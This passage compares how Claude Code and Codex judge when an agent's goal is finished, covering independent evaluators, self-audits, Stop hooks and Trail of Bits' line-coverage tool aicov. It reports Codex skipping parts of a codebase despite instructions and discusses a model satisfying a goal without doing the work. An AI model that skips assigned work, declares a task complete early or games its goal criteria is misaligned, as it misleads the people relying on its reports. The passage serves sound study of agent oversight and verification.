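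This puts the evaluator in much the same position as Advani's judges, though its job can be much easier. Checking a printed test result for failures takes far less judgement than deciding whether an agent handled a customer's request correctly. Advani's results are a stronger warning when the goal is vague, such as finishing everything in a design document.

In Codex, the model doing the work also decides when the task is finished. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the criteria Codex uses to judge whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* states that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". Willison (2026) explains in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the harness prompts the model to continue after each turn until it marks the goal complete or uses up its token budget, if it has one.

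Codex can inspect the work directly. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an audit in which Codex must match each requirement to evidence, such as files or test output, before it marks the goal complete. But if Codex misunderstood the request, it may repeat that misunderstanding in the audit. Vaughan also warned in May 2026 that Codex could lose the audit instructions when the harness summarized a long history.

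The critics in the coding experiment were separate from the agent and could test its work. Claude Code's evaluator is independent but can't inspect the work, and Codex can inspect it but isn't independent. No published test appears to compare the two commands on the same tasks, so it isn't clear which one ends more runs too early.

In Claude Code, users can set a Stop hook to run a script whenever Claude finishes a turn, so the decision to stop can depend on a real test. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it. The security company built a tool, aicov, that records which lines Codex has read. The company also has Codex look for ways a model could satisfy a goal without doing the work, and rewrite the goal to rule them out before the run starts.
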